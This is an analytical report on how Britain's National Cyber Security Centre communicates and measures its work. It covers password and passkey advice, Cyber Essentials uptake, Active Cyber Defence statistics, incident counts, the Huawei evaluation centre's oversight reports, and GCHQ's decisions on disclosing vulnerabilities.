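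*Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* explains the change. Where a service doesn't support passkeys, the NCSC recommends two-step verification, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code. The NCSC said it would update its guidance gradually, and it published a technical paper comparing the security of the different methods from the user's point of view. Specialists can check that comparison, which is useful because the NCSC had relied partly on discussions with companies that want people to adopt passkeys. The public explanation also makes the change easier to follow than a silent edit would. The NCSC sometimes withdraws advice too, as it did with some of its encryption advice in 2025.

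Families get a much shorter version in *Passkeys*, a page from the government anti-fraud campaign Stop! Think Fraud. It says that the NCSC recommends passkeys because they are safer and easier to use, then explains how to set one up. Computer Weekly reported Google's claim that over half of Google's active users in Britain had already registered a passkey, the highest share anywhere. The figure is a poor measure of the NCSC's own influence, because people who register a passkey may not use it regularly, and Google and other companies were promoting passkeys before the NCSC endorsed them.

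### The demand for specific actions

Advice about passwords is easy to act on because it tells people exactly what to do. Much of the NCSC's guidance for organisations sets out principles and outcomes instead. Hannigan records the main criticism of this approach, that it can produce "broad aspirations and not enough detail to be of use to practitioners". He says people made this complaint about the NCSC's guidance in general and wanted more specific action points. He also gives the case for outcomes, which is that detailed instructions go out of date quickly and the right answer depends on the network.

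Both arguments have some force, but for different readers. A bank would find a fixed list restrictive because its engineers can turn a principle into a design, but a small firm may have nobody who can do this.

The NCSC's most specific advice for organisations is the Cyber Essentials certificate, which requires protections in five areas: firewalls, secure settings, control over who can use which accounts, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical check by an outsider. One medium-sized transport business told interviewers for DSIT that it liked the NCSC's comparison of the scheme to locking the door when you leave the house.

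The certificate also spreads the advice through customers and insurers, who have more leverage than the NCSC. Hannigan says that in practice any company wanting to work with the government needs at least this level of protection. In DSIT's interviews, a small technology firm was looking into the scheme "purely because clients are asking for it", and a charity said that insurance would be prohibitively expensive without it. The share of large businesses that require it of their suppliers rose from 10% to 26% in a year, although the survey included only 155 large businesses. Among businesses of all sizes, 3% required it.

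This kind of pressure works on managers who would never read a blog, but it doesn't necessarily convince them. Another charity told DSIT's interviewers that it had never found the standard very useful and was considering the Plus certificate as "a means to an end". A manufacturer said its machines depended on old software that could not comply.

The NCSC also runs schemes for small organisations. Those listed in DSIT's questionnaire include the Small Business Guides, a Cyber Action Plan that turns answers to a few questions into a to-do list, and an online tool for checking one's own security. The NCSC and DSIT have also run a campaign to get small and medium-sized firms to adopt Cyber Essentials. Cyber Exchange's *NCSC launch National Cyber Resilience Campaign* explains that they did so because many such firms think they are too small for anyone to attack.

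The campaign said that one in two small businesses had suffered a cyber attack in the previous year. DSIT's latest survey puts the figure at 46%, but that counts any breach or attack a firm noticed. Among affected businesses of all sizes, 51% had experienced only phishing (deceptive messages meant to get people to click a link or hand over information), and the median cost of the worst incident was £0. A few firms do suffer badly, but "one in two" sounds worse than what usually happens. Ian Levy had criticised security companies for exaggerating threats in much the same way.

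In principle, these tools answer most of the criticism as it applies to small firms. But small firms interviewed by DSIT still asked for simple, step-by-step guides, and some felt the existing advice was for bigger companies. Many of the firms asking for a simple guide may not know that the NCSC already has one, since only 13% of businesses with fewer than 50 employees had heard of the Small Business Guides.

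### What the 1% figure measures

The Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records that in July 2025 the MP Matt Western told Richard Horne that 1% of small businesses were aware of the NCSC. Horne replied that he was "less concerned about their awareness of us" than about whether they knew what the NCSC was saying. He said that the same research found much greater awareness of campaigns such as Cyber Essentials. That scheme has more than 400 accredited companies helping businesses put the basics in place. Horne conceded, however, that there was "still a long way to go".

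Katharina Sommer of the security company NCC Group had cited the figure in the previous session that day, according to the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's transcript. It came from the government's 2025 survey, in which 1% of businesses, across all sizes, named the NCSC as a source of information. The survey question did not measure awareness.

DSIT's questionnaire for the following survey gives the wording. Interviewers ask where, if anywhere, the organisation has looked for information or advice on cyber threats in the past 12 months, without suggesting answers. A manager who knows the NCSC well but hasn't looked anything up that year does not count. Nor does someone who mentions Cyber Essentials or *10 Steps*, because these have separate codes on the interviewer's list.

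The result was the same in the latest survey. Ipsos, a research company, questioned 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone, and asked a random half of them where they had looked for outside advice. Only 44% of the businesses had looked for any, and 1% named the NCSC. More businesses than that probably recognise the NCSC, since those that hadn't looked for advice had no reason to name it, but the figure is still poor for an agency that wants to be the main source of advice. According to DSIT, 4% of businesses named any government or public body, while 27% had gone to an outside consultant or IT provider.

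Horne's reply depends on a different question, which went to the other half of the sample. Interviewers read out a list of schemes and asked which ones the person had heard of. These are DSIT's results for four of them, by number of employees:

| Scheme | 1–9 | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Aware, a campaign for the public and small firms | 29% | 30% | 44% | 60% |
| *10 Steps to Cyber Security* | 15% | 23% | 34% | 49% |
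| Cyber Essentials | 14% | 25% | 56% | 64% |
| Software Security Code of Practice | 21% | 23% | 29% | 51% |

Horne was right that more people recognise the schemes than name the NCSC. But three-quarters of small firms had not heard of Cyber Essentials, the example he chose, and the proportion was higher among the smallest. Even these figures may overstate awareness, because some people probably say yes to any official-sounding name. More of the smallest businesses said they had heard of the Software Security Code of Practice than of Cyber Essentials. That is hard to believe, since the code is a voluntary one for companies that develop or sell software, and the government had launched it only a few months before the interviews.

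Awareness of Cyber Aware, *10 Steps* and Cyber Essentials rose among businesses in the latest survey, after falling steadily since 2020/2021. Awareness has changed little over ten years. Many interviewees said attacks in the news had made their organisations more alert, which may explain some of the rise. Hannigan wrote in 2019 that headlines did more than government initiatives to raise awareness.

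The survey also leaves out several groups the NCSC writes for. Ipsos did not interview families, sole traders, or public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, so the results can't show whether the advice on passwords has reached a retired couple or a self-employed plumber.

### From hearing advice to acting on it

Horne's preference for awareness of the message makes sense only if people then act on it. When Ipsos read out the schemes, 58% of businesses recognised at least one. Of these, 38% said they had changed something as a result (about 22% of all businesses), and 46% said they had done nothing. DSIT reports that both recognition and inaction were up from a year earlier, when 38% of businesses recognised a scheme and 39% of those said they had done nothing. But the list of schemes was longer this time, so it probably picked up more people with only a vague memory of the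 guidance.

Some businesses take the right steps without knowing the official advice. DSIT found that 24% had protections in all five Cyber Essentials areas, although only 17% had heard of the scheme and 5% said they held the basic certificate. In many cases an IT provider may have set up the protections. This supports Horne's view that businesses need not know the NCSC's name, but it also means nobody can tell how much of their protection is due to the NCSC. The 24% is also down from 29% in 2020/2021.

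Hannigan wrote in 2019 that being aware of the problem, knowing what to do and doing it were poorly correlated, and that awareness could rise only so far. Horne told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that organisations which had suffered a breach often said they had more or less known what to do but had not realised how urgent it was. Over the previous year the NCSC had therefore started to address company boards more forcefully, after many years of working mostly with IT professionals, although *10 Steps* had already been written for boards in 2012.

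Small firms may need a different kind of help. In the transcript of the hearing on the website Beyond the Vote, Sommer said that many smaller organisations receive a threat assessment from the NCSC and wonder, "what exactly is it that you'd like me to do?" She wanted security companies and other big businesses to translate the assessments for them. Large companies can also pass on simple advice directly. Horne said that Amazon had emailed all its users encouraging them to turn on two-step verification, as part of a campaign with the NCSC and the City of London police.

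Martin, giving evidence beside Sommer, doubted that advice alone was enough. In 2018 the NCSC noticed suspicious activity by North Korean hackers on an international payments network and warned the banks, 54 of which blocked the attack. But these were some of the richest institutions in the country, and he said it was "not fair" to expect small and medium-sized firms to do what a government or a very large company can. He also gave the example of a 25-person company in Northern Ireland that drew the attention of the same hackers while making a documentary about North Korea. He said no policy could easily protect a business like that, so the government should help it directly and make the technology it uses as secure as possible.

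## What does the NCSC publish about its own results?

Active Cyber Defence can protect people who never read the NCSC's advice. Its services block fake email and get malicious websites removed automatically, which "removes the burden of action from the user", as the agency put it in *Active Cyber Defence The Third Year*. The programme is easier to measure than advice, because the NCSC can count the fake tax websites it got removed and record how long they lasted.

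In 2016 Ian Levy promised to publish results, and in February 2018 he did so in *Active Cyber Defence – One Year On*, a report on the first year. He wrote, "We committed to providing evidence" (quoted in Think Digital Partners, 2018), and gave exact counts of sites, emails and requests.

### The first year's figures

Levy covered four services:

- Web Check looks for security flaws in public sector websites. ITPro's *NCSC blocks millions of cyber attacks launched against UK* put its work for the year at more than one million scans and seven million individual tests.
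- DMARC guards against email that falsely uses a government address. ITPro reported that the NCSC blocked an average of 4.5 million malicious emails a month.
- The public sector DNS filter was answering 1.23 billion requests a week at its peak, in December 2017.
- The Takedown Service finds malicious sites and asks the owner or the hosting company to remove them.

Most of the detail is about takedowns. Think Digital Partners lists 18,067 phishing sites around the world that imitated the British government, and 121,479 phishing sites of any kind hosted in Britain. ITPro treated the smaller number as part of the larger one, although many of the fake government sites may have been hosted abroad. According to CIPP's *HMRC most targeted government body for cyber attacks* (2018), 16,064 of the fake government sites removed, or almost nine in ten, imitated HMRC, the tax authority.

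Levy also compared some results with the period before the programme. Graham Cluley's *One year later, the UK’s Active Cyber Defence is seeing good results* and Holyrood's *National Cyber Security Centre programme prevents millions of cyber attacks* give the main changes:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average time a fake government site stayed online | 42 hours | 10 hours |
| Fake government sites offline within 24 hours | 39% | 65.8% |
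| Median time a phishing site in Britain stayed online | 26 hours | 3 hours |
| Britain's share of global phishing | 5.3% | 3.1% |

These figures are good, but about a third of the fake government sites were still online after a day, and Levy told ITPro that there was "a lot more work to be done". The times presumably start when the service finds a site, so they would leave out any hours it was online before that.

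Levy's report at least let readers see what the NCSC was counting. The NCSC had been less careful a few months earlier. In *National Cyber Security Centre*, its October 2017 press release on its first year, it said it had cut the average time a phishing site stayed online from 27 hours to one. It also said the programme was blocking "tens of millions of attacks every week", which is hard to reconcile with 4.5 million emails a month unless it was counting something else as well.

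### Sites removed and harm avoided

Some journalists read the counts as harm prevented. Banerjee (2018) reported in the *New Statesman* that the NCSC had detected and prevented about 54 million attacks in a year. The "attacks" were probably emails, since 4.5 million emails a month comes to exactly 54 million over twelve months. Most people who receive a phishing email don't fall for it, so the number who would have lost money is certainly far smaller than 54 million.

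The number of sites removed is a poor guide to harm, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a criminal sends out emails linking to a fake bank website, and 40 people enter their account details in the first three hours and another 50 over the next 23. If the NCSC gets the site removed after three hours instead of 26, the number of victims falls from 90 to 40. But the criminal may respond by setting up three sites, each with its own batch of emails. If each site gets 40 victims before it is removed, the NCSC will have removed three sites instead of one, but there will be 120 victims.

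| Case | Sites removed | Hours online | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, slow removal | 1 | 26 | 90 |
| One site, fast removal | 1 | 3 | 40 |
| Three sites, fast removal | 3 | 3 | 120 |

In the last case the NCSC removes three times as many sites just as fast, yet more people lose their details than when it was slow. Fast removal still helps, because three sites lasting 26 hours each would have had 270 victims. But the first two columns don't show whether the public is better off. To find out, the NCSC would need to know how many people gave away their details or lost money, and banks and the police hold much of that information. Criminals do seem to use many sites at once. Think Digital Partners reports that the 121,479 phishing sites in Britain belonged to 20,763 "attack groups", or about six sites per group.

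The share of global phishing sites hosted in Britain is closer to a measure of outcomes, because it doesn't just count the NCSC's own work. It fell by 2.2 percentage points, or about two-fifths. Banerjee described this as a 2% reduction, apparently mistaking percentage points for a percentage. But a criminal can move a fake British bank site from a server in Manchester to one abroad and keep robbing the same customers. The share can also fall because phishing is growing faster in other countries.

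Civil Service Quarterly's *Active cyber defence for the UK* (2018) said the government should care about cyber security to keep the state safe and because the digital economy depends on citizens believing it is safe to be online. Levy's figures don't directly measure the state's safety or citizens' confidence, but they are good evidence that the NCSC got phishing sites removed much faster. That is useful, though a more modest achievement than preventing 54 million attacks.

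### Why an adviser inside GCHQ has to report

Researchers at King's College London spent 2018 studying whether the programme could expand beyond the public sector. In *UK Active Cyber Defence*, Stevens, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) found early signs that the programme had reduced low-level cybercrime against government agencies and the people who use their services. They saw no significant technical obstacle to offering it more widely. They also thought it might become a public good, meaning something that everyone can use without leaving less for others.

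The NCSC had no legal power to make anyone adopt these protections and did not want any. Stevens and colleagues concluded that all progress therefore depended on "high standards of transparency, partnership and public reporting", particularly because the NCSC is part of GCHQ. An internet provider that adopts the filter may have to explain to its customers why it uses an intelligence agency's list of sites.

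The researchers hoped that consumers would eventually favour companies that provided the protections by default, but few consumers choose a broadband company for its DNS filter. The data are more likely to influence engineers and managers at these companies, who can compare the NCSC's results with their own.

The NCSC needs to persuade people, so it has a reason to publish, but also a reason to choose flattering numbers. The number of phishing sites removed won't reassure someone who worries that GCHQ might use a filter for other purposes. Figures on how many sites it had blocked by mistake, and how quickly it restored them, would be more relevant. Stevens and colleagues listed "function and mission creep" among the risks of expansion.

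The project had public research funding and aimed to be independent, though meetings with Levy and his colleagues helped its authors. The authors called the programme cost-effective, but outsiders would struggle to check this without a published budget for it.

### The later reports

Levy's second report came out in July 2019 and covered 2018. It added case studies, including one about a criminal who used a fake airport email address to try to defraud thousands of people. Intelligent CIO Europe said that blocking the emails had saved "potentially thousands" of people from losing money, but the number who would have believed the emails is unknown.

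The reports became long technical documents. In the fourth, Levy gave 19 pages to takedowns and eight to Mail Check, a service that helps organisations protect their email domains. In the fifth, which covered 2021, he asked readers to suggest better methods, similar projects elsewhere and "data that would be useful in future reports", and gave an address for replies. This invited criticism much more clearly than his 2016 blog had.

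He also explained that a company called Netcraft ran the Takedown Service and found the malicious sites. The totals therefore depend partly on how hard and how well Netcraft searches. If it finds twice as many sites as the year before, criminals may have set up more of them, or Netcraft may have got better at finding them.

The NCSC published full reports at least up to the one covering 2021. It is unclear when the last one appeared or whether the NCSC has formally ended the series.

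In its annual review, the NCSC (2018) promised to take readers behind the scenes with "interviews, testimonials, images and data". The annual reviews include some totals for automated services, but their headline figures are much less detailed than Levy's. For example, the 2026 review reports that Early Warning, which tells organisations about signs that someone may have broken into their systems, alerted 8,500 of them. The total doesn't show how many really had an intruder or how many acted in time. According to Hinton (2026), in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses*, the NCSC thinks the alerts are "likely to have headed off a number of incidents". This may well be true, but the claim doesn't include a figure for the incidents avoided.

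The 2026 review does include some figures for harm. Constantin reported that it cites government research estimating that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations £14.7 billion a year, and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover's own figure of about £196 million in direct costs from a single attack. These figures show how serious the problem is, but not how much worse it would be without the NCSC.

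### What counts as a nationally significant incident?

Of the NCSC's published numbers, the incident counts get the most attention. Insurance Times explains that an incident is nationally significant if it has a serious impact on a large organisation or on local or wider government, or poses a considerable risk to central government or essential services. The NCSC rates some of these incidents as "highly significant", one step below a "national cyber emergency". The 2025 review included 18 highly significant incidents, according to CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report*.

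News outlets defined "highly significant" differently. CPO Magazine said these incidents had a serious impact, while Security On Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* said they had the potential for one. An attack that the NCSC stopped in time would count only under the second definition.

The NCSC handled 371 incidents in the year before this table begins. The last column is the share of incidents handled that were nationally significant.

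| Year to the end of August | Incidents handled | Nationally significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The NCSC receives many more reports than it handles. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives 1,727 reports for the 2025 review, and there were 1,831 for 2026. This was a 6% rise, while nationally significant incidents fell by 61%.

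Richard Horne had treated the earlier rise as a clear warning. At the launch of the 2025 review, he said that the country's exposure to serious attacks was growing at an alarming pace and that "over half" of the incidents handled were nationally significant, though the actual share was slightly under half (204 of 429). Jarnecki (2025), in *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review*, saw the rise in highly significant incidents as a reason to doubt that government strategy was working fast enough.

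The NCSC was more cautious when the count fell. Hinton found no comment on the fall in the 2026 review, only a warning that incident reporting "does not follow a simple year-on-year trend" and that a few very serious incidents had often caused past peaks. The warning is sensible, but it applies equally to the rise that had alarmed Horne.

The fall is also hard to reconcile with what Horne said during the year. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that he told the CYBERUK conference in Glasgow the NCSC was still dealing with about four nationally significant incidents a week. At that rate it would reach 80 in 20 weeks, but 80 was the total for the whole year. He may have been using an average that included the bad summer of 2025, or the NCSC may have changed how it rates incidents. A change of ratings alone can't explain the fall, because the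 total number of incidents handled also fell, by 92, and new ratings wouldn't affect that total. Hinton asked the NCSC what had caused the drop and whether it had measured both years in the same way, but had not received an answer when the article appeared on 3 November.

Horne used another measure in a lecture in June. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026) quotes him as saying that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure "and its supporting ecosystem" in the year to May. This figure covers a different period and category, so it doesn't show how the number of nationally significant incidents changed.

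### Which figures can an outsider check?

Outsiders can't recompute any of the NCSC's incident counts, because it doesn't publish a list of incidents with the date and rating of each. They can only check whether the published figures are consistent with each other. The NCSC has good reasons not to publish the list. Companies are more likely to call for help if they trust it to keep their names private, and some entries could reveal what GCHQ had learned from intelligence.

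Outsiders can check some of the Active Cyber Defence data themselves. A domain's DMARC settings are public, so anyone can look up whether a government department has adopted the standard. Security companies keep their own lists of phishing sites, which researchers could use to roughly estimate how long those in Britain stay online.

The NCSC could also publish more about incidents without identifying victims. New Zealand's NCSC (2026) gives a count for each level of severity every quarter. In the first quarter of 2026 it recorded no national emergencies, 3 highly significant incidents, 10 significant, 15 moderate, 31 routine and 985 minor. It also said it lacked the evidence to link 31% of the 77 incidents it handled with specialist support to either states or criminals. Outsiders can't recompute these figures either, but they could see whether a fall at one level came with a rise at the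 level below, which would suggest that officials had changed their ratings. New Zealand's centre is also part of a signals intelligence agency, so being part of one doesn't by itself prevent this kind of publication.

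## How did it report publicly on Huawei's equipment?

For several years the NCSC helped to publish detailed criticism of Huawei, although it does not name the victims in its incident counts. Huawei, a Chinese firm that is one of the world's largest makers of telecommunications equipment, supplied several British phone and broadband networks. It let security-cleared engineers at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examine its products. An Oversight Board led by the NCSC's chief executive reported on their work every year, and by 2019 its reports were harsh.

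### A laboratory that Huawei paid for

BT, one of Britain's main telephone companies, decided in 2003 to put Huawei equipment into a central part of its network. Officials did not tell ministers at the time, and the *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013) accepted that they should have. At first BT managed the risks itself with GCHQ's help. As Huawei won contracts with other operators, the government wanted protection that covered them too, and HCSEC opened in November 2010 under an agreement with Huawei.

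Huawei owned the centre, funded it and employed its staff, who numbered 38 at the end of 2018. GCHQ used security vetting to control who could work there. Everyone needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until they received it, typically after six months. Three recruits failed vetting in 2017 and had to leave, according to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018).

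### How the centre tested a product

Each year the NCSC, the network operators and HCSEC agreed which products to examine, giving priority to the riskiest, and an NCSC technical director approved the list. The NCSC wanted HCSEC to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years. HCSEC completed 27 product evaluations in 2017 and 39 in 2018, along with a few studies of how several products worked together in an operator's network.

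Huawei's headquarters then had 12 weeks to supply any hardware HCSEC asked for and 30 days to supply source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write. HCSEC's engineers searched the hardware and code for vulnerabilities, and set up copies of customers' networks to test equipment in realistic conditions. They sent their findings to the operators, the NCSC and Huawei's own developers.

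The engineers also had to check that they were looking at the right code. Network equipment runs a binary, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from source code. A supplier could hand over clean source code and install something else, or send the wrong version by mistake. HCSEC therefore tried to compile the source code and compare the result with the binary that Huawei released to customers. It had to be able to show that the two were equivalent, though not necessarily identical. A match would prove only that the engineers had examined the right code, which could still be bad.

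HCSEC had trouble with this test for years. Huawei at first sent it only a subset of the source code for some products. Huawei delivered everything again in 2017, three months ahead of the deadline, and the new packages contained more code. HCSEC and Huawei then tried to produce repeatable binaries for four trial products, but had succeeded with only one by the time of the 2018 report. British operators couldn't install that version because it depended on versions of other software that their networks didn't have.

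According to the board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), some of Huawei's tools could produce different binaries from the same source code, and the virtual machines it used to build software contained material left over from earlier jobs. HCSEC and the NCSC decided that Huawei should redesign the whole build process rather than keep trying to match products one at a time.

### From test results to a public report

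The Oversight Board started work in 2014. Ciaran Martin chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was his deputy, and the other members included officials, more Huawei staff and representatives of BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

Its annual report drew on a technical review by the NCSC and an audit by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, which checked whether HCSEC could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. The report went to the prime minister's National Security Adviser. The board's terms of reference let the Adviser decide who else would see it, so they did not guarantee publication.

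In 2018 and 2019 the board said that its published report contained its full analysis and that it had not needed a confidential annex. All the board's members, including those from Huawei, agreed to both reports. This made it hard for the company to dismiss the findings as an attack by a foreign intelligence agency, but it also gave Huawei's executives a chance to argue for softer wording.

### The findings of 2018 and 2019

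In 2018 the board said for the first time that it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently dealt with the national security risks from Huawei's equipment. One reason was the trouble with matching code to products. Another was that some products contained security-critical software from another supplier, and long-term support for that software would end in 2020, often before Huawei planned to retire the products. Hannigan, who had been responsible for the technical oversight as director of GCHQ, calls the conclusion understated but radical compared with the earlier reports.

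A year later, the report gave the same level of assurance in stronger language. The NCSC told the board that HCSEC's work had revealed "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security competence. HCSEC had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators during 2018, and Huawei had made no material progress on the problems raised in the previous report.

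The most detailed evidence came from comparing two major versions of the software in a 4G base station, which connects mobile phones to a network. The later version was supposed to include Huawei's improvements. HCSEC looked at how each version used OpenSSL, a free and widely used package of code for encrypting connections. Developers normally want a single, current copy of such a package, so they can fix a newly discovered flaw in one place.

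| OpenSSL in the base station software | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, from 4 releases | 6, from 2 releases |
| Partial copies | 304, from 14 releases | 17, from 3 releases |

This was a big improvement, but the later version still appeared to contain code vulnerable to 10 publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

HCSEC also counted the functions that the software used to move data around in memory. The unsafe ones copy data without checking that it fits in the space available, so an attacker who sends too much may overwrite whatever is stored next to it and sometimes take control of the machine. The safe ones have a limit. Huawei's own rules required developers to use the safe functions. These are the counts for a circuit board that handled data from untrusted sources:

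| Task | Calls to safe functions | Calls to unsafe functions | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying blocks of memory | over 5,000 | over 600 | 11% |
| Copying text | over 1,400 | over 400 | 22% |
| Formatting text | over 2,000 | almost 200 | 9% |

An unsafe call is not necessarily a vulnerability, because the programmer may have checked the size of the data beforehand. The counts are therefore better evidence of careless habits than of the number of vulnerabilities. In some places, developers had given an unsafe function a name containing the word "SAFE", which was more worrying because anyone reviewing the code would probably have assumed that the problem was solved. The NCSC wrote that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

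The board gave Huawei until October 2018 to produce a plan for repairing the base station software. The NCSC and the operators found the plan unacceptable. It mostly described how Huawei's processes were meant to work. Huawei then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to change how it developed software. The board welcomed the money but called it "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities", and noted that similar promises since 2012 had brought no discernible improvement.

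Skadden (2019), an American law firm, told its clients that no national government had publicly set out its concerns about Huawei's products in more detail. The board said that "limited assurance" was not a judgement on the current security of British networks, and that the networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. Operators now knew more about the defects and could plan around them. The board was more worried about new products, since HCSEC had not yet examined them and Huawei's teams worked so inconsistently that findings about one product might not apply to another.

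### Bad engineering or sabotage?

The NCSC described the defects as failures of basic engineering competence that a range of attackers could exploit, and said it did not believe they were the result of Chinese state interference. This finding did not make the equipment safe, because a Chinese spy could use a careless programmer's mistake as easily as a criminal could. But it did affect the remedy, since a company can retrain programmers and rewrite bad code, while a customer who finds deliberate sabotage has little reason to accept any further work from that supplier.

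Huawei drew a broader conclusion from this sentence than the NCSC had. Its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, said in a statement from Huawei (2019) that the report attested that the company's equipment "has no backdoors", meaning hidden ways in put there on purpose. The NCSC had given its opinion only about the defects that HCSEC had found, and HCSEC could not even confirm that the code it had read was the code running in British networks. Hannigan says that HCSEC had found no evidence of Chinese state activity through Huawei, but he also admits that telling a flaw from a deliberate backdoor is a matter of judgement. A competent saboteur would presumably make a backdoor look like a mistake, and it would be hard to spot among several hundred real mistakes.

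### What the board left out

The board listed types of vulnerability, such as default passwords and weak cryptography, but did not describe individual flaws in enough detail for a reader to find them. That was sensible while the equipment was still in use. GCHQ has a separate procedure for deciding when to disclose a flaw. The board also withheld the name of the ageing operating system that caused much concern.

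It was discreet about the operators too. The 2018 report mentions one that had installed a system for handling text messages despite problems with the system's evaluation. The report does not name the operator, so customers could not tell whether it was their own phone company. The operator was expected to upgrade to a version that HCSEC could evaluate, but had not yet done so.

The public also could not find out which products HCSEC had never examined. When an MP asked about the risks of evaluating 5G equipment only after it was in use, the minister replied that details of what HCSEC had and had not evaluated were commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Cabinet Office*. In 2019 the board agreed to consider similar objections from Huawei about future reports, as long as it could still report on risks to British cyber security.

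Each page of the 2019 report carries a notice that the information is exempt under the Freedom of Information Act, which is odd for a public document. The Shape of Code's blog post *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019) joked that the security marking lent "an air of mystique" to a meandering management report. It also asked what the board meant by describing HCSEC's researchers as "world-class". The question was fair, because the NCSC had judged the researchers' competence itself and published few details that would let anyone else do so.

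### Could Huawei's employees judge Huawei?

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), which oversees the intelligence agencies partly in secret, at first assumed that GCHQ ran the centre. After learning that Huawei did, the committee concluded in 2013 that a "self-policing arrangement" was unlikely to provide enough assurance or to appear to do so. It recommended replacing the staff with GCHQ employees.

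Kim Darroch, then UK National Security Adviser, investigated and disagreed. In *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he argued that having Huawei employ the staff was the best way to keep complete access to its products, code and engineers. Huawei's non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would make it harder to show their code to outsiders. Testers at government AI institutes also depend on companies for access. Darroch added that taxpayers might face liabilities if GCHQ put itself between Huawei and its customers. He recommended the Oversight Board and the annual audit as safeguards, and gave GCHQ the lead in choosing HCSEC's senior staff. Previously, GCHQ could only veto people through vetting.

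Ernst & Young's audits found no major concerns, but their scope was narrow. The board had agreed that the auditors would not judge the quality of the technical work or whether the overall arrangement was appropriate. They checked things such as budgets, recruitment and the delivery of equipment. The audits could show that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering in these areas, which addresses only part of the ISC's objection.

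The findings are better evidence that Huawei did not control the centre. Staff paid by Huawei documented hundreds of problems in its products, and the board published a highly critical account of them. Still, Huawei had some power over the work. HCSEC described many of the same defects in a 2016 report for the NCSC, and Huawei rejected the findings at the time. In 2020 a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined. The board complained about this in public but did not explain what the matter was.

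Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* presented the discovery of the defects as a sign that the arrangement was working properly, and the NCSC had used almost the same words. That claim has some merit, since an inspection that finds nothing is not much use, but both could also have claimed success if HCSEC had found few defects. A better test is whether Huawei fixed the defects, and by 2019 its record on that was poor.

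### Was limited assurance good enough?

Even a fully independent centre could not have found everything. GCHQ told the ISC that such equipment contained over a million lines of code and that it was "just impossible" to go through it all and be sure of finding every problem.

Hannigan accepts this. He writes that HCSEC was never meant to give complete assurance, which is unachievable, and that the question is "whether the assurance is adequate and better than the alternatives", by which he means a ban on Huawei's products or unmonitored access. He argues that, thanks to HCSEC, the British government understood the company better than any other government or customer outside China.

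He is plainly right that supervised access was better than unsupervised access. It is harder to say whether the assurance was adequate, and he concedes that the answer is partly political because it depends on how much risk a government will tolerate. He was also defending an arrangement he had helped to oversee. He published his paper the month before the 2019 report, in which the board said it had seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could fix the underlying defects.

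Hannigan acknowledges other weaknesses. HCSEC arguably spent its early years improving Huawei's engineering, and there are not enough skilled people to do the same for every supplier. The government had few sanctions. It could damage Huawei's reputation by declaring it untrustworthy, but he thought that removing the company's equipment from the networks would arguably be impossible. Publication mattered a great deal because it was one of the few ways to put pressure on Huawei.

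### When did the public reports end?

The seventh and last published report, the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), covered 2020. Huawei had fixed the vulnerabilities that HCSEC reported that year and had supplied eight product builds whose source code HCSEC could link to the version in use. Only a quarter of the circuit boards with the outdated operating system still needed attention. But the NCSC saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. Years of public and private pressure seem to have led Huawei to repair specific faults but not to change the habits that caused them.

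No report followed in 2022. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeated a *Telegraph* claim that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve publication. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, asked why the government was not releasing the reports. The responsible department did not immediately respond, and Total Telecom said it was unclear whether anyone was still writing them. In June 2024, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that the board's work had ended and that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

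Ministers may have felt they needed the board less after a change in the law. A later ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Telecommunications* explains that the government gained powers to restrict suppliers on national security grounds and used them in 2022 to issue legally binding directions on Huawei. But this does not explain why publication stopped about two years before the department announced that the board had closed, while Huawei equipment was still in British networks. If the *Telegraph* was right, the decision came from a minister outside the NCSC's chain of command.

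## How does GCHQ decide whether to disclose a software flaw?

HCSEC's engineers told Huawei about the vulnerabilities they found so that its developers could fix them. GCHQ's own analysts find vulnerabilities in many other companies' products, but they don't always report them to the companies. A hospital in Leeds and a terrorist group abroad may use the same operating system. If GCHQ reports a flaw in it, the vendor can send every customer a patch (a corrected version of the software), but GCHQ loses a way into the group's computers. The hospital stays exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw if GCHQ keeps it secret.

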